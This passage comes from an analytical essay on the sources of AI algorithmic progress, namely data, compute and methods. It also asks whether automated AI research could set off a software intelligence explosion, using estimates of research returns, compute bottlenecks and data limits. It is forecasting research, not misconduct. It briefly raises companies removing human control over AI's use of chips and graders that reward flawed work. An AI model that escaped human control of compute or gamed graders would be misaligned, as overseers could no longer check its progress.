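L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove. A and α are fitted values that differ between designs. The exponent α, which sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer with the features of early models. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.33, so it slightly more than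 doubles each time compute increases tenfold.

By extrapolation, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. For the much larger budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer, as developers first scaled it | 352-fold |
| Balancing model size and text by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
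| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The total works out to 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes make up most of it, and both matter more as compute grows.

These figures are extrapolated to the 2023 budget of about 10^22 FLOP, which is more than 10,000 times the compute used in any of the experiments. The total could be as low as 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower, or as high as 35,860-fold if it were 25% wider. Better training settings for LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since far fewer researchers have tried to scale LSTMs than transformers.

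However, the estimate may understate how much progress depends on compute. It assumes a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which kept growing with compute.

Gains like these make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year and never changes the design. Its software appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. But Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts model is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the software shows no improvement when compared with one.

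A software-only intelligence explosion would lack the growth in compute that produced these gains. Forethought considers this a limit on compute rather than data, and suggests it could halve r, which measures how much software progress a given increase in research brings.

### Why the answers differ

Gundlach and colleagues measured progress by loss on a fixed kind of text and did not compare datasets. Better data can raise a model's benchmark scores without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages. A co-author pointed this out in a LessWrong discussion of Millidge's post, *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, where some readers had treated the paper as evidence about data's share of progress. A few algorithms and growing compute could explain most of the fall in loss, while better data explains much of the rise in benchmark scores.

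Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to fit these findings together. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, divides progress into five kinds:

- **Core learning methods.** Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, these have probably brought less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Longer inputs.** New methods let models handle much longer documents, which is valuable but hard to express as a saving in compute.
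- **Tuning for particular hardware.** This can save a lot, but it has a ceiling, because a chip can't do more than 100% of its possible work.
- **Better data.** This includes expert work, filtering and distillation.
- **New kinds of training and use.** Reinforcement learning, for example, gives models abilities that efficiency figures don't describe well.

Byrnes suspects that some high estimates count the same progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication between them cuts the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then raise the share back to 60%. If the company counts that as a 1.5-fold software gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it exaggerates its total progress.

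As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, tuning 2.5 and better data 8. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that the account is possible.

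Some readers thought Byrnes gave too little credit to algorithms. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon that may double efficiency by itself. Byrnes first estimated the gain from core methods at 3- to 5-fold, then raised the estimate to 10-fold after such comments.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same data, so better data can't explain the improvements. Based partly on this contest, Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimates that efficiency at this scale rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026.

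Gundlach suggests that better data brought a gain of perhaps 2- to 4-fold over a similar period. GPT-2's developers trained it on the same text many times, and later researchers saved compute by using more text with fewer repetitions. Gundlach counts this as a better use of data rather than better data, and therefore doubts that data quality explains most progress in general. Gundlach finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

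The estimates are easier to compare side by side.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Counts better data? | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | Yes, but only web text and similar sources | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach, speedrun | Loss, small models | No | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to large models | No | 2.1-fold |
| MIRI, median | Capability of released models | Yes | 16-fold |
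| Ho, best guess | Capability, including later training | Yes | 10-fold |

The two highest figures include better data, which fits Millidge's argument. But they also cover much larger models and some of the gains from training after pretraining, so data alone may not explain why they are higher. Nobody has repeated Patel and Han's experiment near the scale of a leading model.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as data. When a model learns from its own successful solutions, the new training data exists only because someone invented a suitable training method. One of Byrnes's readers argued that the resulting gains count as algorithmic progress, as they clearly do for a Go program that learns entirely from self-play. For a forecast, this classification matters less than whether the gains can run out, as those from selecting web pages eventually will.

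### Whether automated researchers could improve data faster

Even if most past progress came from data, automation might speed it up. Patel and Han report a reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many past improvements in pretraining data look like something automated researchers could find by experiment. These researchers could train models on different selections of text, see which does best, and try again. Ho adds that progress from data may depend less on larger training runs than progress from algorithms like the transformer. Better reinforcement learning environments might even be enough to drive an intelligence explosion, though Ho doesn't know how far that could go.

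Lambert doubts that AI could take over this work so easily. Researchers often improve data by looking through it, developing an intuition and trying things they could not have inferred from a score. While building Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small synthetic dataset for teaching the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning, which Lambert calls a lucky find. A commenter on Interconnects replied that the fast scenarios already allow for such difficulties, since their largest speed-ups begin only when AI is better than the best people at every part of AI research, including the messy work on data.

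Quick experiments can also mislead. In Mohri and colleagues' study, the filters that helped small models most eventually held larger ones back, so an automated researcher that tested only small models would have chosen the wrong data for a very large model. But the sizes at which this reversal happened followed a regular pattern, and researchers could predict them by testing several model sizes, which takes more compute than a single small experiment but far less than a full training run.

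Faster experiments would help automated researchers find the best selection of existing text sooner, but wouldn't add new text. To keep improving models after that, the researchers would have to produce new data. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's post, AI companies already do this by identifying a valuable skill that their models lack, building tasks to teach it, and including those tasks in the next training run. AI is beginning to automate parts of that process.

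## Limited compute and diminishing returns in AI research

In an intelligence explosion, AI research keeps getting faster after AI takes it over. Even with plentiful data, this might not happen, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, they have only roughly the chips that exist when it begins.

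### When progress speeds itself up

In a March 2025 report, Forethought uses a toy example to explain the problem. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

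The outcome depends on the returns to research, r. When the total research ever done doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r, which is fourfold if r is 2 but only 1.6-fold if r is 0.7.

The threshold for acceleration follows if the speed of research is proportional to the level of software:

1. To double software efficiency, researchers must increase the total amount of research by a factor of 2^(1/r).
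2. The total grows by that factor every time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.
3. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month, which halves the time.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table shows the first five doublings if the first takes 30 days.

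| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Days for each doubling | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | about 84 |
| 1 | equally long | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | about 296 |

With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 102 days. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what software can do with a fixed number of chips, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit.

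Even in the slowing case, with r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient in the first ten months. Forethought compares this very roughly to a year of today's progress from better software and more chips combined, but the speedup would start from AI that can already do all of AI research.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past human research by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. According to Forethought, Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

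These estimates come from fields other than automated language model development, so forecasters have to adjust them. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from the computer vision estimate and makes five changes.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
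| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods bring further gains | about 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | about 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware | about 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easy ideas before 2030 | about 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden think r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. From that range, they estimate about a 60% chance that r will be above 1 when AI takes over the research.

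The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold. For example, the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. The final estimate would be about 1.02 with a multiplier of 1.7, and about 0.6 with no adjustment for capability. The evidence allows for acceleration but hardly favours it over a slowdown.

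### How fast an explosion could be

To estimate how much progress an explosion would bring, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software progress to become only about 8 times faster at first, with a range of 2 to 32. Many of the new researchers would duplicate each other's work, and all would share the same chips for experiments.

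For the same reasons, they expect later changes in speed to be more gradual than in the simple formula. They multiply the formula's exponent by a number p, so each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Their median for p is 0.3, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.23 times as fast. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down stays at r = 1. With r = 2, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last instead of 71%, and with r = 0.7, it takes 9% longer instead of 35%.

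They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated researchers. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, and progress begins to slow.

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, where three years is the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. By a rough calculation, they also estimate about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

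A company also has to train each new generation of AI, which can take months. Toby Ord examines this delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In common models of self-improvement, AI improves continuously, whereas Ord counts the time it takes to get from one system to its successor. If each generation takes three months, there are four a year, however large each improvement is. Progress could still be very fast, but the curve of progress can't become vertical unless the time between generations keeps shrinking.

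Developers could shorten training runs by using some of their efficiency gains for speed. In an example from Forethought's 2025 report, software becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer uses a factor of 3 to finish training sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful system. A two-month run would then take about 20 days. Training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, as long as efficiency keeps improving fast enough to allow both shorter runs and more powerful systems.

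### Whether extra thinking can replace chips

A new training method may seem promising but fail when tested, and testing it requires chips. If AI produces hundreds of times as many ideas but the number of chips stays the same, most ideas may have to wait to be tested, and adding researchers would then do little to speed up research.

How much limited compute holds back AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, they are complements and the scarce one limits progress.

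The difference becomes enormous when thinking is abundant. Suppose thinking and compute are equally important at the start, and a company then adds thinking without adding chips. The standard formula gives the following increases in effective research:

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as much thinking | 10,000 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98-fold | 2.00-fold |
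| 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30-fold | 2,550-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labor is 0.5 and the number of chips is fixed, no amount of extra thinking can more than double the pace of AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an intelligence explosion with fixed chips and an elasticity below 1 would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

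Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, one per company and year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more compute per researcher. Comparing the two trends directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers replace each other easily.

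They then repeated the analysis, assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Each unit of compute had become cheaper, but leading models had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

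The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, the ratio one news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments the companies could run. The estimate near zero therefore reflects changes in the number of employees and is almost no evidence of what companies do when large experiments become scarce.

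The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Better software lets researchers repeat an old experiment with less compute, so Forethought argues that a fixed stock of chips could support more and more experiments. But the same improvement lets a company train a more powerful leading model. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers must test their ideas near that new level, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise.

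Some evidence suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little training. According to Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that having a tenth of their compute would slow them down by 40%. If nothing could substitute for compute, the slowdown would be closer to 90%.

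But those researchers were describing a world in which human thinking is still scarce, so their answers don't show what would happen with 900 times as much thinking and no additional chips. Limited compute is therefore a serious reason to expect a slower explosion, but whether it would stop one is unknown.

### Past gains that relied on more compute

Fixed chips could also reduce r for a reason unrelated to testing ideas. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. If so, part of the apparent return on past research came from buying more chips.

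Forethought's notes on such algorithms report a projection from those experiments in which software became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, measured at the growing training budgets of those years. That is about 14.4 doublings, or one every 7 months. With training compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, which is 7.3 doublings, or one every 13 months.

The amount of research is the same in both calculations, but it produces half as many doublings of software, so r falls by half. An estimate of 1.4 becomes 0.7, which means progress slows down instead of accelerating. The reduction may be greater, since almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the single switch to the transformer. Halving Davidson and Houlden's final figure of 1.2 as well would be a mistake, because they have already made a cut of nearly this size for fixed hardware.

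According to the notes, this history could also make a software explosion more likely. If each scale of compute makes new inventions possible, an explosion that begins with far more chips than we have today might lead to many inventions that nobody has had the hardware to discover. We can't tell from past research how many of these there are.

### Three arguments from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad made a general case against runaway self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs strong evidence, and that research usually brings diminishing returns. For example, the number of researchers needed to keep computer chips improving at a constant rate rose about 18-fold from the early 1970s to the 2010s. He adds that a process with many parts can get stuck on any one of them, and that exponential growth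 in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings.

Chip research had diminishing returns, but they were still very high by the measure that matters for an explosion, which is how many times performance doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the number of components on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is only about 4 doublings, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of performance. Davidson estimates that this ratio, called r, is between 5 and 7 for computing hardware, though Forethought warns in citing his estimates that they may be somewhat too high. Chip progress still didn't become explosive, because chips could not do the research themselves.

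The argument from chess ratings depends on how ratings are scaled. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so steady growth in points is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad is right that a good argument for an explosion has to show more than improvement, and the estimates of r are an attempt to do that. Their weakness, as he would expect, is that they extrapolate from human research to conditions that have never existed.

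Using more recent data, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If that means each improvement in AI leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large, the later improvements shrink toward zero and together add 11% to 25% to the original gain. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with nearly any other technology.

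The economics writer Noah Smith summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration when the article appeared in September 2026.

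A good reply is that the loop is weak now because people still do much of the work. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. By Amdahl's law, doing that 26% instantly would make the whole job at most 1.35 times faster, but that limit no longer applies once AI does all of the work. Measurements taken while AI does a quarter of the work may therefore greatly understate how strong the loop would be once it no longer needs people.

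Full automation would not fix the other problem Naam describes, the rising cost of progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith also summarises, found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is what r measures, and Naam and Forethought disagree about how large r is.

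Nathan Lambert bases a third argument on experience training language models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in training a model after pretraining lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

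Lambert also expects large groups of agents to repeat each other's work and bring smaller and smaller gains. People will still decide who gets the compute, and Lambert doubts that a company would hand AI billions of dollars' worth of chips to run experiments entirely on its own.

Estimates of r already include some of this friction, because human researchers also duplicate work as their numbers grow. Lambert's point is a reason to lower the estimates further only if agents are worse at dividing up the work than people. That is plausible, since many copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas. Human control over chips is a different kind of limit, because a company in a race could choose to remove it.

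The objection about narrow goals is harder to answer. Forecasters assume AI that can replace human researchers at every part of the job, and Lambert argues that progress on measurable tasks doesn't by itself lead to such AI. If Lambert is right, an intelligence explosion might still be possible after full automation, but full automation would take much longer.

### What researchers observe now

Five weeks after Naam's article, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, as measured by Anthropic's own index of AI capabilities. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

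Different ways of analysing the benchmarks put the speed-up at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica notes that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where Lambert would expect AI to do well. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

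The finding weakens Naam's claim that there is no acceleration, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. To detect an explosion, researchers would have to see the pace keep rising because of AI's own improvements, without a matching increase in chips, money or staff.

GovAI reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. But Smith cites Theo Jaffee's observation that, in OpenAI's own data, AI had not yet fully automated even smaller research tasks. AI can finish many long tasks and still fail often enough that people have to stay involved.

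### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

The main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In the passages Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because researchers can check the results and much of the progress comes from great persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as people.

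Patel has long argued that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and repeats this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The new forecast assumes that AI research is a field where thousands of rounds of checked practice can make up for that weakness. The comparison with mathematics works well for tasks such as making a program run faster, but less well for new training methods, which can require a large experiment to check.

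The researcher Ege Erdil expects much less from automated research than Davidson and Houlden, who expect a software intelligence explosion to last for several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that it was unlikely to last for more than one, which Davidson and Houlden equate to about a year of AI progress at the recent rate.

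## Whether data limits would stop AI from improving itself

The estimates of r are based on research by humans, who could always draw on more human data. Automated researchers would have to keep improving software after human data had yielded most of its benefit. For an intelligence explosion, the length of the resulting delay matters less than whether it grows from one step to the next.

### The case that AI research needs outside data

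Transformer reports Tom Reed's view that a need for data would slow AI self-improvement from the start, because AI first has to master the work of developing models. That work includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of parallel projects, running computing clusters the size of small cities and sensing which ideas are promising. People learn these skills on the job, and much of what they know has never been written down. Other knowledge doesn't exist yet, because nobody has run the studies that would produce it.

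Reed imagines every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera, narrating the job and helping whenever the AI has a problem. Even then, Reed suspects that developers would need months of recordings just to begin, that their first attempt to train on them would fail, and that they would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Small delays like these could add up to several years.

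The example shows how slowly unwritten knowledge might turn into training data, but a software intelligence explosion doesn't need new chips. An AI company can turn knowledge about its own research into training data much more easily, because it employs the experts, owns their code and experimental results, and can watch the work every day.

Reed's better evidence is how developers add skills today. Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments, says each one takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed takes this to suggest that practice on one task does little for others, and asks whether people will still be spending a week on each such problem throughout an intelligence explosion.

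That pace might be enough for AI research alone. A thousand engineers working 50 weeks a year could fix 50,000 failures, and AI can do a growing share of this engineering. The method would fall short if research required far more than 50,000 separate skills, or if new failures appeared as fast as engineers fixed old ones.

Reed makes an exception for programming, because a program's text is the work itself, while most text about other jobs only describes them. AI research is in between. Its code and logged results are records of the work, but published papers usually leave out failed experiments and the reasons for trying the one that succeeded.

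Automatic scoring can also miss important flaws. Reed reports that on SWE-bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A company that improved its models only against such scores could wrongly conclude from rising scores that the models were getting better at research.

Herbie Bradley, who proposed the distinction between quantity, quality and coverage, objects more generally to forecasters who "model AI labs as a black box separate from the world" (quoted by Reed). AI companies buy data from outside, as they buy chips, and Depue says they are on course to spend more than $100 billion a year on it by 2030. If Bradley is right, forecasts need to treat data as a separate input with its own costs and delays, which the forecasts based on r do not do.

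### What AI researchers name as the limit

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most worked, or had worked, at a leading AI company or a university. Sixteen mentioned something that could limit the automation of AI research or change its course. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in 5. One research scientist at a leading company saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

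The interviews were open-ended, so someone who never mentioned data might still consider it important. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and a single researcher sorted the answers into themes. The numbers suggest that compute comes to mind more readily than data, but they can't show how common each view is among AI researchers.

Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good from bad. A PhD student explained that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience find it hard to recognise the valuable ideas, so a company would struggle to collect many reliable judgments for a model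 to learn from.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson's reply in Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks is the most detailed. He first concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research if practice on one task continues to help little with others. That accepts much of Reed's case, but a delay before AI starts improving itself doesn't determine whether progress accelerates afterwards.

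Davidson starts the self-improvement loop at "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. AI could reach parity without matching people at everything, because its speed, knowledge and huge number of copies could make up for some weaknesses. Davidson expects the main weakness to be learning from little data, since today's models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

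People would therefore keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists. Davidson guesses that people and AI together might contribute ten times as much thinking as people alone, which would make software progress about three times as fast.

From then on, Davidson expects companies to solve most data problems themselves. When AI does a research task badly, the company can study the failure where it happened. It can then have AI think for a long time to produce a good example, or build practice tasks with careful scoring. Human experts can help until AI overtakes them, which he expects to happen fairly late in the explosion.

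### Needing less data

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem during the explosion, since he counts a falling need for data as part of software progress. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much it reduces the compute needed for training, but it doesn't always reduce the data needed. Suppose engineers cut the compute for each training step a hundredfold without changing how much a model learns from each token. The same chips could then train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, but that text might not exist. If engineers instead find a way for the model to learn more from each token, they can improve it without any new text.

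The evidence is mixed on how much algorithmic progress has come from making data go further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 argument by Anson Ho and colleagues that most of it has. Davidson finds it unclear how much more sample-efficient language models have become. Still, a company short of text could use the compute saved by better algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at tasks.

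### Data better than any expert can provide

Davidson is more concerned about data quality. He uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. An expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment would be near the ceiling, and a skilled undergraduate's would be below it.

So far, developers have improved their data by getting closer to this ceiling. They filtered out poor web pages, then hired increasingly expert people. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

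To improve beyond the best examples in its training data, AI has to construct better ones. One method is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, train it to reach the same answer quickly, and repeat the process with the improved model. AlphaZero learned from its own searches in a similar way. But the long thinking takes scarce compute, while an expert could have supplied a good example directly.

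Davidson expects progress to slow once, when AI passes the ceiling, but not to stop. Experts can already create tasks whose solutions they can check but couldn't find themselves. When a model solves one, it creates data no person could have provided. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 show that this can work, at least where checking is reliable.

The slowdown may also be small. Davidson points out that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time, and that progress there plausibly hasn't slowed. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence about progress above the ceiling, because human experts could still write and check the tasks during that time.

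Cunningham and colleagues add that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning environments, and that AI could help design future ones.

### New techniques without a literature

Another obstacle, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax", is that newly invented techniques have no human literature for models to learn from. AI might match human researchers with today's techniques and speed up research for a while, then fall below human level when it has to use techniques it invented itself.

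Writing a few papers for the next model to read wouldn't solve this, because a model that learns inefficiently needs many varied examples. AI could write them, but that takes extra compute, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. A company could also stay with familiar techniques, but it would miss better ones. Davidson expects companies to overcome the problem by improving how models learn.

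He adds that AI will eventually have an advantage in learning new techniques. Human researchers also start with little experience of a new technique, but thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at the same time.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that the loop could get that far. To choose good experiments in a fast-changing field, researchers must learn to judge new methods from very few examples. If research depends on that judgment, progress might not accelerate until AI learns about as efficiently as people do.

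Davidson answers a related objection by arguing that people would keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce, so AI could reach parity without learning as efficiently as people. But as AI sped up everything else, the human parts would take up a growing share of the time and limit the pace until AI could do them too.

### Whether the delay grows

Davidson's conclusion that progress would still accelerate depends on every step being delayed by about the same percentage. In his example, every step takes 50% longer, so later steps are still shorter than earlier ones.

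Data problems can stop progress from accelerating if the delay they cause grows with each doubling of software efficiency. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last when data isn't short. Suppose data problems lengthen each doubling by a factor that grows g-fold from one doubling to the next. Each doubling then takes 0.71 × g times as long as the last, so progress stops accelerating once g reaches about 1.41. The table shows five doublings, the first of which would take 30 days without a data shortage.

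| Effect of the data shortage, with r = 2 | Days for each doubling | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | about 84 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 45, 32, 23, 16, 11 | about 126 |
| Every step takes 15 extra days | 45, 36, 30, 26, 23 | about 159 |
| The delay factor starts at 1 and grows 1.2-fold per step | 30, 25, 22, 18, 16 | about 111 |
| The delay factor starts at 1 and grows 1.41-fold per step | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
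| The delay factor starts at 1 and grows 1.6-fold per step | 30, 34, 38, 43, 49 | about 195 |

If, for example, human experts needed 15 days to write and check new tasks, however fast the AI was, this would add a fixed 15 days to each doubling. Progress would still speed up, but no doubling could take less than 15 days.

For any r above 1, acceleration stops when the delay factor is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/r) with each doubling. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, which gives a much smaller margin than r = 2. At 1.2, a delay factor that grows by 12% per doubling is enough to stop acceleration. In their fuller model, where speed changes more gradually, 3.5% is enough.

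Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, and growth of 3.5% per doubling compounds to about 41% over that period. If data problems caused no delay at first but gradually made steps 41% longer by the end, they would cancel all the acceleration. Davidson uses a 50% delay in his example and says he would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. So a delay he considers possible could prevent acceleration for some time if it built up gradually.

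Acceleration might not resume once the delay levelled off. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after roughly three to nine doublings. A delay that grew fast enough throughout that period would prevent any acceleration, although software could still improve enormously.

Davidson expects an equal delay at each step because, above the human-quality ceiling, AI never has a stock of better human data to use. This lack makes every step harder, but it slows later steps no more than earlier ones. The argument is good as far as the missing human data is concerned, but replacing that data could still get harder.

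A proof checker stays just as reliable as AI improves, but a grader that can rank today's research plans may fail to recognise a much better one. Work by Yi and colleagues suggests that training could then reproduce the grader's mistakes. Each generation of AI might need a better grader than the last, though that AI could also help to build it.

In experiments by Qin and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues, larger models benefited less from synthetic text, which gives some reason to expect a growing delay. But even the larger models were small, and the text came from simple rewriting rather than long reasoning with careful checks.

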